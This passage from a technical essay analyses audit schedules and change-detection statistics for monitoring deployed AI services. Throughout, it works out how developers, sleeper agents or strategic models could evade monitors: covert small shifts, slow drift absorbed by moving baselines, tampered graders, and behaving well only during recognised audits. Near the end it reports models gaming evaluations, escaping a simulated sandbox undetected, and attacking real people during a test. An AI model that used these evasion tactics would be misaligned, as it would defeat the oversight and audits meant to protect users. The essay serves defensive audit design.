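
| Case | Random reviews | Calendar |
|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| A review costs $1 instead of $5 | 1.7 | 3.2 |
| Reviews are more informative (m = 46) | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| A full audit costs $10,000 instead of $50,000 | 2.7 | 1.4 |
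| Changes are ten times rarer | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Harm is ten times worse | 8.9 | 10.0 |

The ranking depends mostly on the price and quality of the reviews and the price of a full audit. The harm and the rate of change now affect it too, but only slightly.

Choosing γ is easier than choosing α because the best γ minimises (c + K/γ) ln γ, which contains neither λ nor L. Here the best γ is about 106,000 reviews, and using it instead of one million saves only 0.1 cents per interaction. If the operator suspends a feature after every alarm, K for false alarms also includes the value of the lost service, and the best γ is higher.

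The assumption that full audits are perfect favours the calendar. If each audit had only a 50% chance of finding the change, the best calendar would cost 5.5 cents. The cost of random reviews would rise less, to about 4.8 cents, even if the operator reset the statistic to zero after every audit that found nothing.

### Unknown rates of change and harm

Operators rarely know λ or L. A clean record gives little information about λ. After ten million interactions without a change, a rate of three in ten million is still compatible with the record at the 95% level. The record also leaves out any change that nobody detected.

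An operator can tolerate moderate errors in its estimate of λL. If the estimate is wrong by a factor of four in either direction, the cost of reviews and harm is 25% above its minimum. If the estimate is wrong by a factor of ten, the cost is 74% above the minimum, and if it is wrong by a factor of 100, the cost is about five times the minimum. The same percentages apply when reviews follow a calendar.

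The harm L is harder to estimate, and firms have a reason to set it too low. A firm that counts only a tenth of the harm, because the rest falls on other people, will audit about a third as often as it would if it counted all of it. L is also an average. It is $0.10 whether every interaction does ten cents of damage or one in ten million does $1 million. The formula gives the same audit fraction in both cases, although in the second there is a 12% chance of a million-dollar accident before the alarm.

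Bandit methods can explore without an estimate of λ. Under Li, Hsieh and colleagues' schedule, the gaps between rounds of exploration grow with the square root of the time since the last alarm. An operator who timed audits this way would audit often after each alarm and less often as time passed without another, so the gaps would be longest for a change that came long after the last alarm. The schedule also has a parameter that sets how much to explore overall, and choosing it for safety audits would again require a value for L.

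## Where does the schedule fail when the shift is adversarial?

An attacker who wants to avoid an audit can choose when the system changes, choose how much it changes, or tamper with the scores. CUSUM's guarantee covers only the timing, and Moustakides shows that it holds even if the timing depends on everything the operator has observed. The theory fixes the changed distribution f₁ in advance, but an attacker can choose f₁ after learning γ.

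*Detecting Changes in Hidden Markov Models* (2019) treats the change as a decision by a "change-imposing mechanism" and classifies detection problems by the information used to make it. That information may be unrelated to the data, or it may include the operator's observations, a hidden state of the system, or both. In an AI service, three different parties could make the decision.

| Source of the shift | What it can probably observe | What it controls |
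|---|---|---|
| Hostile users | Answers to their own prompts | Their prompts and when they send them |
| A developer that changes a model without saying so | The scores, γ and the audit dates, if it helps run the monitor | The model |
| A model that behaves strategically, adjusting its answers to avoid correction | Prompts, its own answers and its internal state | Its answers |

Users usually know the least about the detector, and each controls only a small part of the traffic. Most of the theory assumes an adversary who knows everything about the detector, which may be true of a developer.

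### When normal service reveals nothing

In Banerjee and colleagues' two-threshold policy, the operator provides normal service until the CUSUM statistic W exceeds the lower threshold B. Suppose the shift changes nothing that the operator observes in normal service. Every observation then has a likelihood ratio of 1, so CUSUM adds ln 1 = 0 each time and W stays at zero. If B is zero or higher, the detecting mode never starts and the operator never calls an audit.

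When the likelihood ratio is 1, the Shiryaev-Roberts statistic R still rises by 1 with each observation, so it exceeds B after about B observations whether or not the system has changed. The operator therefore sets the time between reviews by choosing B. If expert reviews find problems in 2% of answers before a change and 20% after it, and B is 1,000, the first review comes after 1,001 answers. If the expert finds nothing wrong, R drops to 818 and the next review comes 183 answers later. If the expert finds a problem, R rises tenfold and the reviews continue.

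Shiryaev's procedure also responds to elapsed time, because the probability that a change has occurred rises between observations. *Disorder Detection with Costly Observations* (2020) shows that an operator who has used up a limited number of observations may still do best to wait for that probability to rise before declaring a change.

Lo and Bloch (2026), in *Covert Bayesian Quickest Change Detection*, show how much of the work the timer does if audits also have to stay hidden. Their operator learns nothing from ordinary use and has to send probes, but an adversary is watching for them. If a is the permitted probability of a false alarm, the average delay is to first order

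$$\frac{|\ln a|}{|\ln(1-\rho)|},$$

which is the delay of a timer without any probes. Probes rare enough to stay hidden shorten it only by an amount that grows with the square root of |ln a|. With a 1-in-10,000 chance of a change at each step and a at 1%, the timer alone takes about 46,000 steps.

The Shiryaev-Roberts timer has its own weakness because it advances steadily only if normal service is completely uninformative. *Probability-Maximizing Change Detection* (2026) proves that with an informative signal, R still rises by one per observation on average when nothing has changed. But R stays low most of the time, and the average comes from rare runs of suspicious results that make it very large.

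An attacker who keeps an informative score looking normal can stop R from rising to the review threshold as answers accumulate. For example, each pass from the crude grader that flags 10% of answers before a change and 50% after it multiplies 1 + R by 0.56, so R levels off at 1.25 during a long run of passes. For the grader whose flags rise from 1% to 2%, R levels off at 98. With B at 1,000, neither grader's passes would ever trigger a review, whereas a useless grader would trigger one after 1,001 answers.

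Chance flags still start some reviews, as they do with CUSUM, but an attacker can make these reviews rarer too. Suppose the operator uses CUSUM with the 1%-to-2% grader and sets B at 3. At the normal rate of flags, W crosses B about once every 2,300 answers. If the flagged share falls to 0.5%, it does so only about once every 180,000 answers. A strategic model could lower its flagged share this far, and so face fewer expert reviews, by being unusually careful about everything the grader scores while doing harm that the grader doesn't recognise.

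### Expensive audits widen the blind region

While the statistic is below B, a shift that normal service doesn't reveal goes undetected. How long this blind region lasts depends on the price of an audit. Take the earlier calendar of perfect audits, with price K, rate of change λ, harm L and I interactions between audits, and write x = λI. The total cost is lowest when

$$1-(1+x)e^{-x}=\frac{\lambda K}{L},\qquad B=1-e^{-x}.$$

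B is the probability that the change has already happened when the operator audits. As long as audits are cheap, B is about √(2λK/L), so quadrupling the cost of an audit doubles both B and the time between audits. The table uses the earlier figures of one change per ten million interactions and $0.10 of harm per interaction, with 10,000 interactions a day.

| Price of an audit | Lower threshold B | Time between audits |
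|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 10% | 104 days |
| $50,000 | 30% | 355 days |
| $500,000 | 81% | 4.6 years |
| $1 million or more | 100% | No audits |

A $1 million audit costs as much as the harm it prevents, because a repaired system runs for an average of ten million interactions before it changes again.

These intervals balance the cost of audits against the risk from accidental changes. An accidental change happens, on average, halfway between audits, but a developer that replaces the model the day after an audit has nearly the whole interval before the next one. The rate λ is also misleading here, because past accidents can't be used to predict when someone will choose to attack.

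### Shifts too small to detect in time

Even if the monitor does measure the harm, an attacker can make the shift so small that evidence hardly accumulates. Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2025), in *Quickest Change Detection in Continuous-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, study an attacker who knows γ and chooses the size of the shift accordingly. The operator observes a continuous random signal whose average drift rises from zero. For CUSUM with alarm threshold A, exact formulas exist:

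$$\gamma=\frac{e^{A}-A-1}{D},\qquad \text{delay}=\frac{e^{-A}+A-1}{D}.$$

The operator sets A to get the desired γ, and the second formula then gives the delay. The result depends on γD, the average evidence a change would produce during the mean time to false alarm.

| As γ grows | Delay |
|---|---|
| γD grows without limit | about ln(γD)/D |
| γD approaches a positive constant | a fixed fraction of γ |
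| γD approaches zero | about γ |

In the last two cases the shift is *covert*, which means that the delay grows in proportion to γ instead of its logarithm.

*Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (Ramtin, Nain and Towsley, 2026) proves similar results for separate observations, such as scored answers. In this setting the two formulas are normally approximations, because W jumps past the threshold instead of landing on it. The jumps shrink as the shift shrinks, so the formulas become exact in the limit. The proof covers normal and exponential distributions, and scores with finitely many values, such as a grader's flags.

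The next table is for normally distributed scores with a standard deviation of 1 and γ at one million. Each total is the harm per observation multiplied by the delay, first with harm proportional to the shift in the mean and then with harm proportional to D. The two totals are in different units, so they can only be compared within a column.

| Shift in the mean | γD | Delay | Total harm, proportional to shift | Total harm, proportional to D |
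|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5,000 | 1,500 | 150 | 7.5 |
| 0.01 | 50 | 61,000 | 605 | 3.0 |
| 0.0033 | 5.4 | 233,000 | 768 | 1.3 |
| 0.0014 | 1 | 464,000 | 656 | 0.46 |
| 0.0001 | 0.005 | 936,000 | 94 | 0.005 |

If harm is proportional to the size of the shift, a shift of 0.0014 standard deviations does about four times as much total harm as one of 0.1, because it goes undetected about 300 times as long. Lorden's first-order formula for detection delay, ln γ / D, doesn't apply to shifts this small. It would give a delay of 13.8 million observations, far longer than the average wait for a false alarm.

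The most harmful shift in this example is about 0.0033, which causes five times as much harm as a shift of 0.1. The attacker doesn't need to find it exactly, since any shift between 0.001 and 0.01 causes at least 73% of the maximum harm. Keeping γ secret is weak protection because the most harmful shift is inversely proportional to the square root of γ, so an attacker whose guess at γ is wrong by a factor of ten in either direction still causes most of the possible harm.

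More generally, suppose the harm per observation grows as Dʳ, with r between 0 and 1. (The 2026 paper writes ρ for this exponent.) Ramtin and colleagues prove that the attacker's total harm is then at most of order

$$\gamma^{\,1-r},$$

and that the attacker reaches this order by keeping γD near a constant. A shift in the mean of a normal distribution has D equal to half its square, so harm proportional to the shift corresponds to r = ½ and a maximum of order √γ.

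Small shifts lose their advantage if harm is proportional to D. Halving D then halves both the harm per observation and the rate at which evidence against the attacker arrives, and these two effects cancel in the total harm. But a smaller D also lowers the threshold the operator needs for the same γ, so total harm falls, roughly as ln(γD). In the table, the shift of 0.0014 does a sixteenth as much harm as the shift of 0.1.

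For an AI service, harm is usually better modeled as proportional to the shift than to D. If the share of harmful answers rises by a small amount ε, the number of extra victims is proportional to ε, but D is proportional to ε². Harm would be proportional to D only if small rises were almost harmless, perhaps because users catch occasional errors but not frequent ones.

However, a shift can go undetected for a long time without causing many incidents. Suppose a grader flags 1% of answers in normal operation, and the most harmful covert shift raises this to about 1.03%. At 10,000 answers a day, that shift goes undetected for a little over three weeks and produces about 76 extra flagged answers. An open jump to 2% produces about 21 extra before the alarm, if the operator sets the threshold for exactly one false alarm per million answers. Whether 76 incidents are tolerable depends on how serious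 each one is.

### A detector tuned to larger changes

So far the operator has known the attacker's f₁ and tuned CUSUM to it, which is the most favourable case for detection. A CUSUM tuned to a shift of 0.1 drifts downwards whenever the actual shift is below 0.05, so it raises an alarm only by chance, although somewhat sooner than if nothing had changed.

With γ at one million, the same kind of calculation shows that the attacker's best choice against this detector is a shift of about 0.008, which lasts about 360,000 observations and does 19 times as much total harm as an open shift of 0.1. The maximum harm also grows faster with γ, roughly as γ/ln γ instead of √γ. In the grader example, where the operator has tuned CUSUM to a rise from 1% to 2%, the attacker can cause about 220 extra flagged answers over roughly 320,000 answers.

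An attacker who can tamper with the scores can delay detection without keeping the shift small. *Byzantine Fault Tolerant Distributed Quickest Change Detection* (2013) proves that if CUSUM combines readings from several sensors and treats them all as honest, a simple attack through one compromised sensor makes the delay proportional to γ. An operator who adds up the scores of several AI graders would have the same problem if a developer or a strategic model controlled one of the graders.

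### Baselines that learn

All these calculations assume that normal behaviour stays the same. For systems that learn in service, an operator may prefer a baseline that is updated as they change. *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) shows that such a baseline also absorbs hostile changes if they come slowly enough.

In the main experiments, five AI agents based on GPT-4o-mini answered questions from their own memories and learned from one another. Of the 50 questions, 40 had fixed answers and 10 had answers that changed over time. Agents that never replaced an answer they already had soon fell to about 20% accuracy on the changing questions, no better than chance. Forbidding the agents to learn would therefore have made them easier to monitor but much less useful.

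The detector reduced the state of the whole group at each step to a single number and compared it with the average over a baseline period. It raised an alarm when the difference exceeded a set number of standard deviations. Ordinary learning caused repeated false alarms when the baseline was fixed at steps 100 to 300. Using the latest 200 steps as the baseline avoided most of them.

In a further test, one agent was a "sleeper" that behaved normally until step 400 and then began giving other agents a planted phrase instead of an answer. When the probability of giving the phrase rose to 75% within 10 steps, the moving baseline detected the attack. When the same rise took 800 steps, the control limits moved with the group, and the state mostly stayed within them. The slow attack also left the honest agents less accurate than the fast one did.

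Suppose a score drifts by 0.001 standard deviations per observation, and the baseline is the average of the latest 200 observations. The baseline then lags behind the current score by only 0.1 standard deviations. With limits at three standard deviations, the chance of an alarm at each observation rises from 0.27% to 0.28%. After 10,000 observations the score has moved by ten standard deviations, but the operator has received hardly any more alarms than if it had not drifted.

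Helm and colleagues' main theorem shows how an attacker can exploit this. The sleepers spread a fixed expected number of planted answers evenly over L periods, each with as many observations as the baseline. As L grows, the number of planted answers in each period approaches zero, and the probability of an alarm approaches its normal level. But the expected total stays the same, so the group still moves as far as the attacker intended.

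The theorem holds only if the target is below a ceiling that depends on the system and there are enough sleepers to reach it reliably. It also assumes that, without an attack, the monitored numbers are independent and keep the same distribution, which the paper acknowledges was not true in its simulations. The paper also assumes that the group's displacement is proportional to the number of planted answers, without deriving this from the agents' behaviour.

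CUSUM with a moving baseline doesn't solve the problem. It can catch a somewhat faster drift, because it adds up deviations too small to set off an ordinary chart, but changed observations look normal once they fill the baseline period. An attacker can also keep each deviation below the amount that CUSUM subtracts at every step. With a fixed baseline, CUSUM would accumulate the slow drift, but also changes from legitimate learning.

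Larger simulations, with up to 100,000 agents, used a simple program instead of the language model to save money. In one setting, 100 sleepers among 100,000 agents planted their phrase in the memories of 57% of the others, and the chart raised no more alarms than in matching runs without an attack. But with a smaller pool of questions, where a single sleeper reached every other agent, the alarm rate was 40% to 80% above normal in groups of 1,000 or more. No single alarm would have proved an attack, but comparing alarm rates over many runs would have revealed the increase.

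Helm and colleagues conjecture that no monitor can both tolerate all legitimate learning and detect every hostile drift. They prove this only for the two kinds of baseline they studied.

Hostile users could exploit a moving baseline by teaching a learning system harmful behavior a little at a time. A developer could do the same with a long series of small updates. Nagaraj's method is also vulnerable to this because it compares each version only with the one before it.

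### Provoking false alarms

Hostile users can also set off the alarm deliberately. This is easy because the detector responds to flags whatever their cause. Suppose the 1%-to-2% grader is set to one false alarm per million answers. If attackers send enough bad prompts to double the flagged share, the alarm comes after about 2,100 answers, and they need to provoke only about 21 flagged answers to trigger it. The lower threshold is even easier to cross. With B at 3, five flagged answers in quick succession are enough to start expert reviews.

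If a system gives 10,000 answers a day, attackers who provoke 100 flags a day could cause nearly five alarms a day. If each alarm led to a full audit at a hypothetical price of $50,000, the operator would spend over $200,000 a day. An operator would stop auditing long before spending that much, which may be what the attackers want.

Raising γ is a poor response because it does little to stop attackers from provoking alarms and lets a second, covert attacker do much more harm. Multiplying γ by 100 makes chance alarms 100 times rarer, but attackers who provoke flags deliberately would need only about 12 more of them per alarm. The most harm that a covert shift can do grows as √γ, even against a perfectly tuned detector, so it would rise tenfold.

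Accepting the higher flag rate as normal also slows detection. If the baseline moves from 1% to 2%, a real fault that adds another percentage point has an information rate of 0.0022 instead of 0.0039, and the first-order delay rises from about 3,500 answers to 6,200. A better defence is to count each user's day as a single observation, as with other dependent answers. The attackers then need about 21 accounts instead of 21 prompts, which is harder but still possible.

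Provoking a false alarm doesn't worsen CUSUM's guaranteed delay. If the operator audits after the alarm, finds nothing and resets W to zero, an attacker could change the system immediately afterwards. Lorden's worst case already assumes that W is at zero when the change happens.

### Fixed baselines, cautious designs and compulsory audits

Fixed baselines are the most direct defence against slow drift. An operator can keep a copy of the approved model, as Richter and colleagues do, and compare the current model with that copy instead of last week's version, so that small changes add up to a large difference. However, legitimate updates then trigger more alarms, each of which someone has to investigate. A reasonable compromise is to move the baseline only after an audit has approved the new behaviour, so that a slow attack has to pass an audit each time the baseline moves. The original baseline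 must also be free of manipulation, because any attack already under way when the operator recorded it would affect what counts as normal.

A related method helps if a slow attack eventually becomes a large, lasting shift. *Quickest Change Detection under Transient Dynamics* (Zou, Fellouris and Veeravalli, 2017) studies changes that pass through several temporary phases before reaching a final state. Two versions of CUSUM are asymptotically optimal for this problem even if the operator doesn't know how long the phases last. But the operator has to model the distribution in each phase, and an attacker can choose a path that the model doesn't include.

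The operator can use Unnikrishnan and colleagues' design for the least favourable change in a class to detect covert shifts, but an attacker can exploit the limits of the class. *Distributionally Robust Quickest Change Detection using Wasserstein Uncertainty Sets*, for example, requires a class that excludes the distribution of normal behaviour. This always leaves a small gap between normal behaviour and the mildest change in the class, and an attacker can operate inside it.

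But the operator can tune the detector so that attacks inside the gap do little harm. In the example with normally distributed scores and γ at one million, the operator could tune CUSUM to a shift of 0.0033, the one that does the most total harm against a perfectly tuned detector. No other shift in the mean would then do more total harm than that one. The maximum is about 770, compared with about 2,900 for the detector tuned to a shift of 0.1. However, detecting an open shift of 0.1 would take about 6,600 observations instead of 1,500. An operator who worries mainly about attackers should accept this slower detection, though it's probably the wrong choice for one who worries mainly about accidents.

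None of this helps if the score doesn't measure the harm. The operator then needs audits that happen whatever the monitor shows. Lubenia and Banerjee's cap on the number of monitor readings between audits ensures this, and so does a calendar. If full audits always find a change, auditing every million interactions means a shift can go undetected for at most a million interactions. At $0.10 of harm per interaction, that limits the damage to $100,000, even if the attack is perfectly timed. At $50,000 per audit, this protection costs $0.05 per interaction, about one and a half times the total cost of the cheapest calendar in the earlier comparison.

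A required minimum of single-answer reviews is weaker, because an attacker can also evade detection by experts. Suppose experts find problems in 2% of answers and an attacker raises the share to 2.1%. With γ at 10,000 reviews, even a CUSUM tuned to exactly this rise needs about 6,500 reviews to detect it, which takes nearly two years at ten reviews a day.

Compulsory audits also work better against some parties than others. Hostile users can't easily keep their attacks out of a thorough review of past conversations. But a developer that knows the audit date can restore the approved model for the day, and a strategic model that recognises an audit can behave well until it is over.

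## Does random or hidden audit timing repair the failure?

Anyone who can compute the statistic can anticipate an alarm as easily as a scheduled audit. CUSUM's total W depends only on the scores and on settings that the operator fixes in advance, so a developer that helps run the monitor can tell how close the next audit is. With the grader tuned to a rise from 1% to 2%, each flag adds 0.69 to W. If W is at zero and the alarm threshold is 8.3, the grader must flag at least 12 more answers before the alarm can go off. The developer could switch to a cheaper, more harmful model and restore the approved one whenever W came close to the threshold.

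If the operator draws audit dates at random, the developer may know the chance of an audit this week but not whether one will happen. As long as the auditor arrives without notice, the developer can no longer behave well only on audit days. But if the chance of an audit is small, the developer may still decide to risk misbehaving.

### An inspection game

Suppose an inspector decides every quarter whether to audit a developer, and the developer decides whether to run the approved model or a cheaper one. The cheaper model saves the developer G = $200,000 a quarter and causes H = $500,000 of harm. An audit costs the inspector K = $50,000 and detects the cheaper model, if it is running, with probability s = 80%. Detection prevents the harm, and the developer pays a fine of F = $1 million. The table gives the average pay-offs in thousands of dollars, with the inspector's first.

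| | Approved model | Cheaper model |
|---|---|---|
| Audit | −50, 0 | −150, −600 |
| No audit | 0, 0 | −500, 200 |

If the inspector always audited, the developer would keep the approved model and the audits would be a waste of money. If the inspector never audited, the developer would switch, and an audit would be worth its price. The only stable outcome is for both to choose at random. When the inspector audits with probability q, switching brings the developer G − qsF on average, so it is unprofitable if

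$$q>\frac{G}{sF}.$$

Here that means more than 25%. The inspector gains from auditing only if the probability that the developer switches is above K/(sH), or 12.5%. In equilibrium, the inspector audits in 25% of quarters, the developer runs the cheaper model in 12.5% of them, and the inspector loses an average of $62,500 a quarter.

The inspector can do much better by announcing the probability and keeping to it. At 26% the developer never gains by switching, so the inspector pays only for the audits, at $13,000 a quarter. But these audits never find anything, so the inspector is tempted to skip them. A legal duty to audit with a stated probability would help.

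Doubling the fine halves the audit probability needed for deterrence. Without a commitment, however, the inspector responds by auditing less often, and violations don't become rarer, because the 12.5% violation rate depends only on the inspector's own costs. If sF is below G, even an audit every quarter deters nobody.

Deterrence begins only above a threshold, so an inspector can waste audits by spreading them too thinly. An inspector with enough audits for 13% of quarters deters nothing with a constant 13% chance of an audit, but could announce a 26% chance in half the quarters and deter violations in those. Police forces similarly concentrate surveillance in crackdowns. *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2010) shows that intermittent periods of heavy surveillance can be part of the best strategy for a variety of police objectives, and finds support for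 the theory in Belgian traffic data.

### Random or fixed dates?

If the change is an accident, random timing only adds delay, because there is nobody to deter. The average wait from the change to the next audit is half an interval with fixed dates, but a full interval with random dates at the same average rate. In the earlier example of a $50,000 audit every 316 days, the average wait would double from 158 days to 316. Even at the best rate for random audits, one every 224 days, the total cost rises from 3.2 to 4.5 cents per interaction.

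*Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) studies a firm that benefits from a reputation for quality and an inspector who can learn the quality only through costly inspections. The inspections also give the firm a reason to make an effort. If information is the main concern, the best policy that keeps the firm at full effort is to inspect at fixed intervals. If incentives are the main concern, the inspector should inspect at random, with the same chance at every moment, because under a fixed schedule the firm has the least reason to make an effort just after an inspection, when the next one is furthest away.

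In a 2018 version of their paper, Varas and colleagues describe a policy that combines random inspections with a break after each one. The inspector keeps one list of recently inspected firms and another of all other firms, and randomly inspects only those on the second list. An AI regulator could do the same, but each developer would then know after an audit that it would not be audited again for a while.

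In *Should the Timing of Inspections be Predictable?*, Ball and Knoepfle (2023) consider an agent whose long-term project ends in either a breakthrough or a breakdown. The inspector fires the agent if an inspection reveals shirking. Fixed inspection dates are best if work mainly speeds up breakthroughs, and random dates are best if work mainly delays breakdowns.

A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose the project ends at rate r₁ if the agent works and r₂ if the agent shirks, with discounting included in both rates. The expected cost of an inspection planned for time t is then proportional to e^(−r₁t), because the inspector expects the agent to work. The threat it poses to a shirker is proportional to e^(−r₂t). If work delays breakdowns, r₂ is larger than r₁, so the threat falls faster than the cost as t increases. A random choice between early and late dates then gives a stronger threat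 than a fixed date with the same expected cost. If work speeds up breakthroughs, r₂ is smaller than r₁ and the fixed date gives the stronger threat.

Safety work mostly prevents failures, so this argument supports random audits of developers. But *Relational enforcement* (Wagner and Knoepfle, 2021) finds that fixed inspection cycles are best when the inspector wants the agent both to comply and to report lapses voluntarily. The inspector suspends the cycle while the agent reports that it is out of compliance.

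In Wong's *Dynamic Monitoring Design* (2022), the employer can design the monitoring itself as well as its timing. The best design for sustaining effort produces rare but informative bad news at random times, and the employer dismisses the worker as soon as it arrives. Over time the bad news becomes rarer and more precise. For deterrence, this favours occasional thorough audits over constant superficial ones.

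These models fit a developer fairly well, since it has a reputation, plans ahead and can pay a fine. But they assume that audits come as a surprise, and an outside auditor who must first negotiate access gives the developer weeks of warning. Auditors who already have access, like the six METR employees at Anthropic, could start without notice, so their audits are harder to prepare for than a yearly one.

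The inspection models fit an AI model much less well. An AI model caught by an audit may be retrained or withdrawn, but this deters only a model whose choices depend on what will happen to it later. Many deployed models also keep no memory between conversations and don't know when the last audit took place, so they can't predict a fixed date any better than a random one. They could still recognise an audit by its content. Since the inspector mainly wants information about the model, fixed dates may be good enough, as long as the developer isn't the one hiding the change.

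### A guarantee that ignores the scores

Suppose the operator audits each week with probability q, whatever the scores have been, and an audit finds an existing problem with probability s. The chance of finding it in any given week is qs, so

$$P(\text{wait}>n\text{ weeks})=(1-qs)^n,\qquad \text{mean wait}=\frac{1}{qs}.$$

With q at 10% and s at 90%, the mean wait is 11 weeks, with a 5% chance that it exceeds 32 weeks. The wait doesn't depend on the information rate D or on γ, so an attacker gains nothing by keeping W at zero. The operator can still run CUSUM and add an audit after each alarm, which can only shorten the wait. But the operator must not cancel a random audit because the scores look good, since whoever controls the scores would then control the audit timetable again.

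A fixed audit every ten weeks would cost the same and find a lasting accidental change sooner, after about six weeks on average, but a developer that knew the dates could evade it indefinitely. At $50,000 per audit, either schedule costs about 7 cents per interaction for a service with 10,000 interactions a day, about twice as much as the cheapest calendar.

The guarantee depends on s being the same at every audit, regardless of earlier results. Suppose the audit always finds half of all problems and never finds the other half. Then s is 50% on average, but the mean wait to detect a problem in the second half is infinite. Repeating a test suite can't find a problem that the suite doesn't measure, so successive audits should use different methods.

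The same weakness appears if the system behaves differently when someone examines it. If s₀ is the chance of finding the problem in a system that behaves as usual, r is the probability that the system recognises the audit, and h is the probability that it then hides the problem, then

$$s=s_0(1-rh).$$

The next table uses s₀ = 90% and q = 10% a week. The last column gives the quarterly audit probability that would deter the developer in the inspection game if the audit had the same s.

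| Recognises the audit (r) | Then hides the problem (h) | s | Mean wait | Probability needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 90% | 11 weeks | 22% |
| 50% | 50% | 68% | 15 weeks | 30% |
| 95% | 10% | 81% | 12 weeks | 25% |
| 95% | 50% | 47% | 21 weeks | 42% |
| 95% | 100% | 4.5% | 222 weeks | Impossible |

A system that recognises almost every audit but rarely acts on that knowledge is therefore easier to catch than one that recognises only half of them but acts on it more often.

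### Do models act on recognising a test?

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before their release, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that several of the properties that make models easy to monitor were weakening. One of its results concerns Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96% of the runs of one pre-deployment test, the model considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026).

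The 96% measures how often the model raised the question of whether it was in a test, not how often it concluded that it was or changed its behaviour. The figure is therefore at most an upper limit on r for that test, and it gives no value for h. It also needs to be compared with the rate in ordinary use, because a model that suspects a test just as often during real work can't use that suspicion to misbehave only when it isn't being audited.

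Anthropic's own figure comes closer to measuring behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains that an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal state reviewed transcripts of automated audits, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the internal readings connect awareness of a test to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6 in 43% of transcripts, Opus 5.5 in 36% and Opus 5 in 32%. But cheema objects that the system card, the document Anthropic publishes about a model's tests, gives neither the direction nor the size of the effect. A model could equally have chosen to be more careful or less careful.

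The rate at which models mention being evaluated can also fall. According to Forkast, the safety lab Apollo Research found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being in an alignment evaluation in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The newer model didn't necessarily recognise fewer tests, because it may have recognised some without mentioning it. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

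To measure h, researchers have to vary what the model believes and see whether its behaviour changes. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, did this with a task designed to tempt models into taking a forbidden shortcut. Adding one line saying the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut the share of runs in which Claude Fable 5.2 cheated from 34% to 7%. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the share fell only from 57% to 53%. An auditor who wanted a 95% chance of seeing Fable 5.2 cheat at least once would need 8 runs without the line and 42 with it. peralice spent a couple of days on the work, tested a single task, and calls the result very tentative.

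A larger study, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), got a different result when it compared six models' behavior in safety evaluations and in similar situations in real use at OpenAI. All six did worse in the evaluations. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation did not significantly change its success rate, but telling it the evaluation's purpose had a large effect, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct. The gap between evaluation and real use was largest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly. In such cases an audit would exaggerate the problem instead of missing it.

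Believing it is being tested can even make a model more dangerous. During a cybersecurity evaluation at AISI in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) recreated the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

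The evidence therefore doesn't support a single value of h, or even a consistent direction for the effect. An operator can estimate the effect for its own system by giving it the same tasks with and without signs of a test, as peralice did, and can repeat the experiment with each new model.

Agents also give monitors less evidence when they know they are being monitored. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI found its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once they knew a monitor was watching. AISI tested a monitor that checked only actions, not reasoning. When Mythos 5.2 tried to escape the most weakly protected simulated sandbox, it succeeded without setting off an alarm 45% of the time, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. Those tests used a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, and the monitor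 caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions.

### Probes that stay hidden

If a system reacts to signs of a test, the operator can try to hide the tests among ordinary requests. Lo and Bloch calculate how many probes can stay hidden from an adversary who knows the probing policy and watches everything that follows.

At each step the operator sends a probe with probability β and otherwise sends an ordinary request. Every feature of a probe must sometimes occur in ordinary requests too, because a feature found only in probes would reveal the audit the first time it appeared. Let χ² measure how different probes look from ordinary requests. For example, if 40% of probes and 10% of ordinary requests contain odd wording, then χ² = 0.3²/(0.1 × 0.9) = 1. Each step adds at most β²χ² to the adversary's evidence of probing, so halving β halves the number of probes but cuts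 this limit to a quarter.

Suppose the operator limits the adversary's total evidence of probing to δ = 0.02. The adversary's chance of missing the probing plus its chance of wrongly suspecting it is then at least 90%, compared with 100% for a blind guess. Under this limit, the operator can send about 14 probes over 10,000 steps but only about 141 over a million, because the number of probes grows with the square root of the number of steps.

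If T is the average delay, B the average number of probes between the change and the alarm, and a the permitted probability of a false alarm, then Lo and Bloch prove that

$$T\,|\ln(1-\rho)|+BD\ \ge\ |\ln a|-\frac{|\ln(1-\rho)|}{\rho},\qquad B\le\sqrt{\frac{\delta T}{\chi^2}}.$$

The first term is evidence from the passage of time and the second is evidence from probes. For a fixed δ, the operator gets the most probes by keeping β constant. Lo and Bloch's policy does this and raises the alarm when the probability of a change reaches 1 − a. The policy's delay matches the lower bound to second order as a shrinks.

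In the earlier example with a 1-in-10,000 chance of a change at each step, a timer without probes stopped after about 46,000 steps, so its average delay was about 36,000 steps. If each probe is as informative as one expert review, hidden probing could shorten that delay considerably, but not below about 5,300 steps. An operator who probed openly at every step would have a delay of fewer than 60 steps. Secrecy therefore makes detection at least 90 times slower in this example, although hidden probing also uses far fewer probes.

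The adversary in the theory adds up small clues over time, so how well the theory fits an AI audit depends on who is watching for the audits. A developer that keeps logs can do this over months, but a model without memory between conversations can't, so the operator could safely probe the model much more often than the square-root limit allows.

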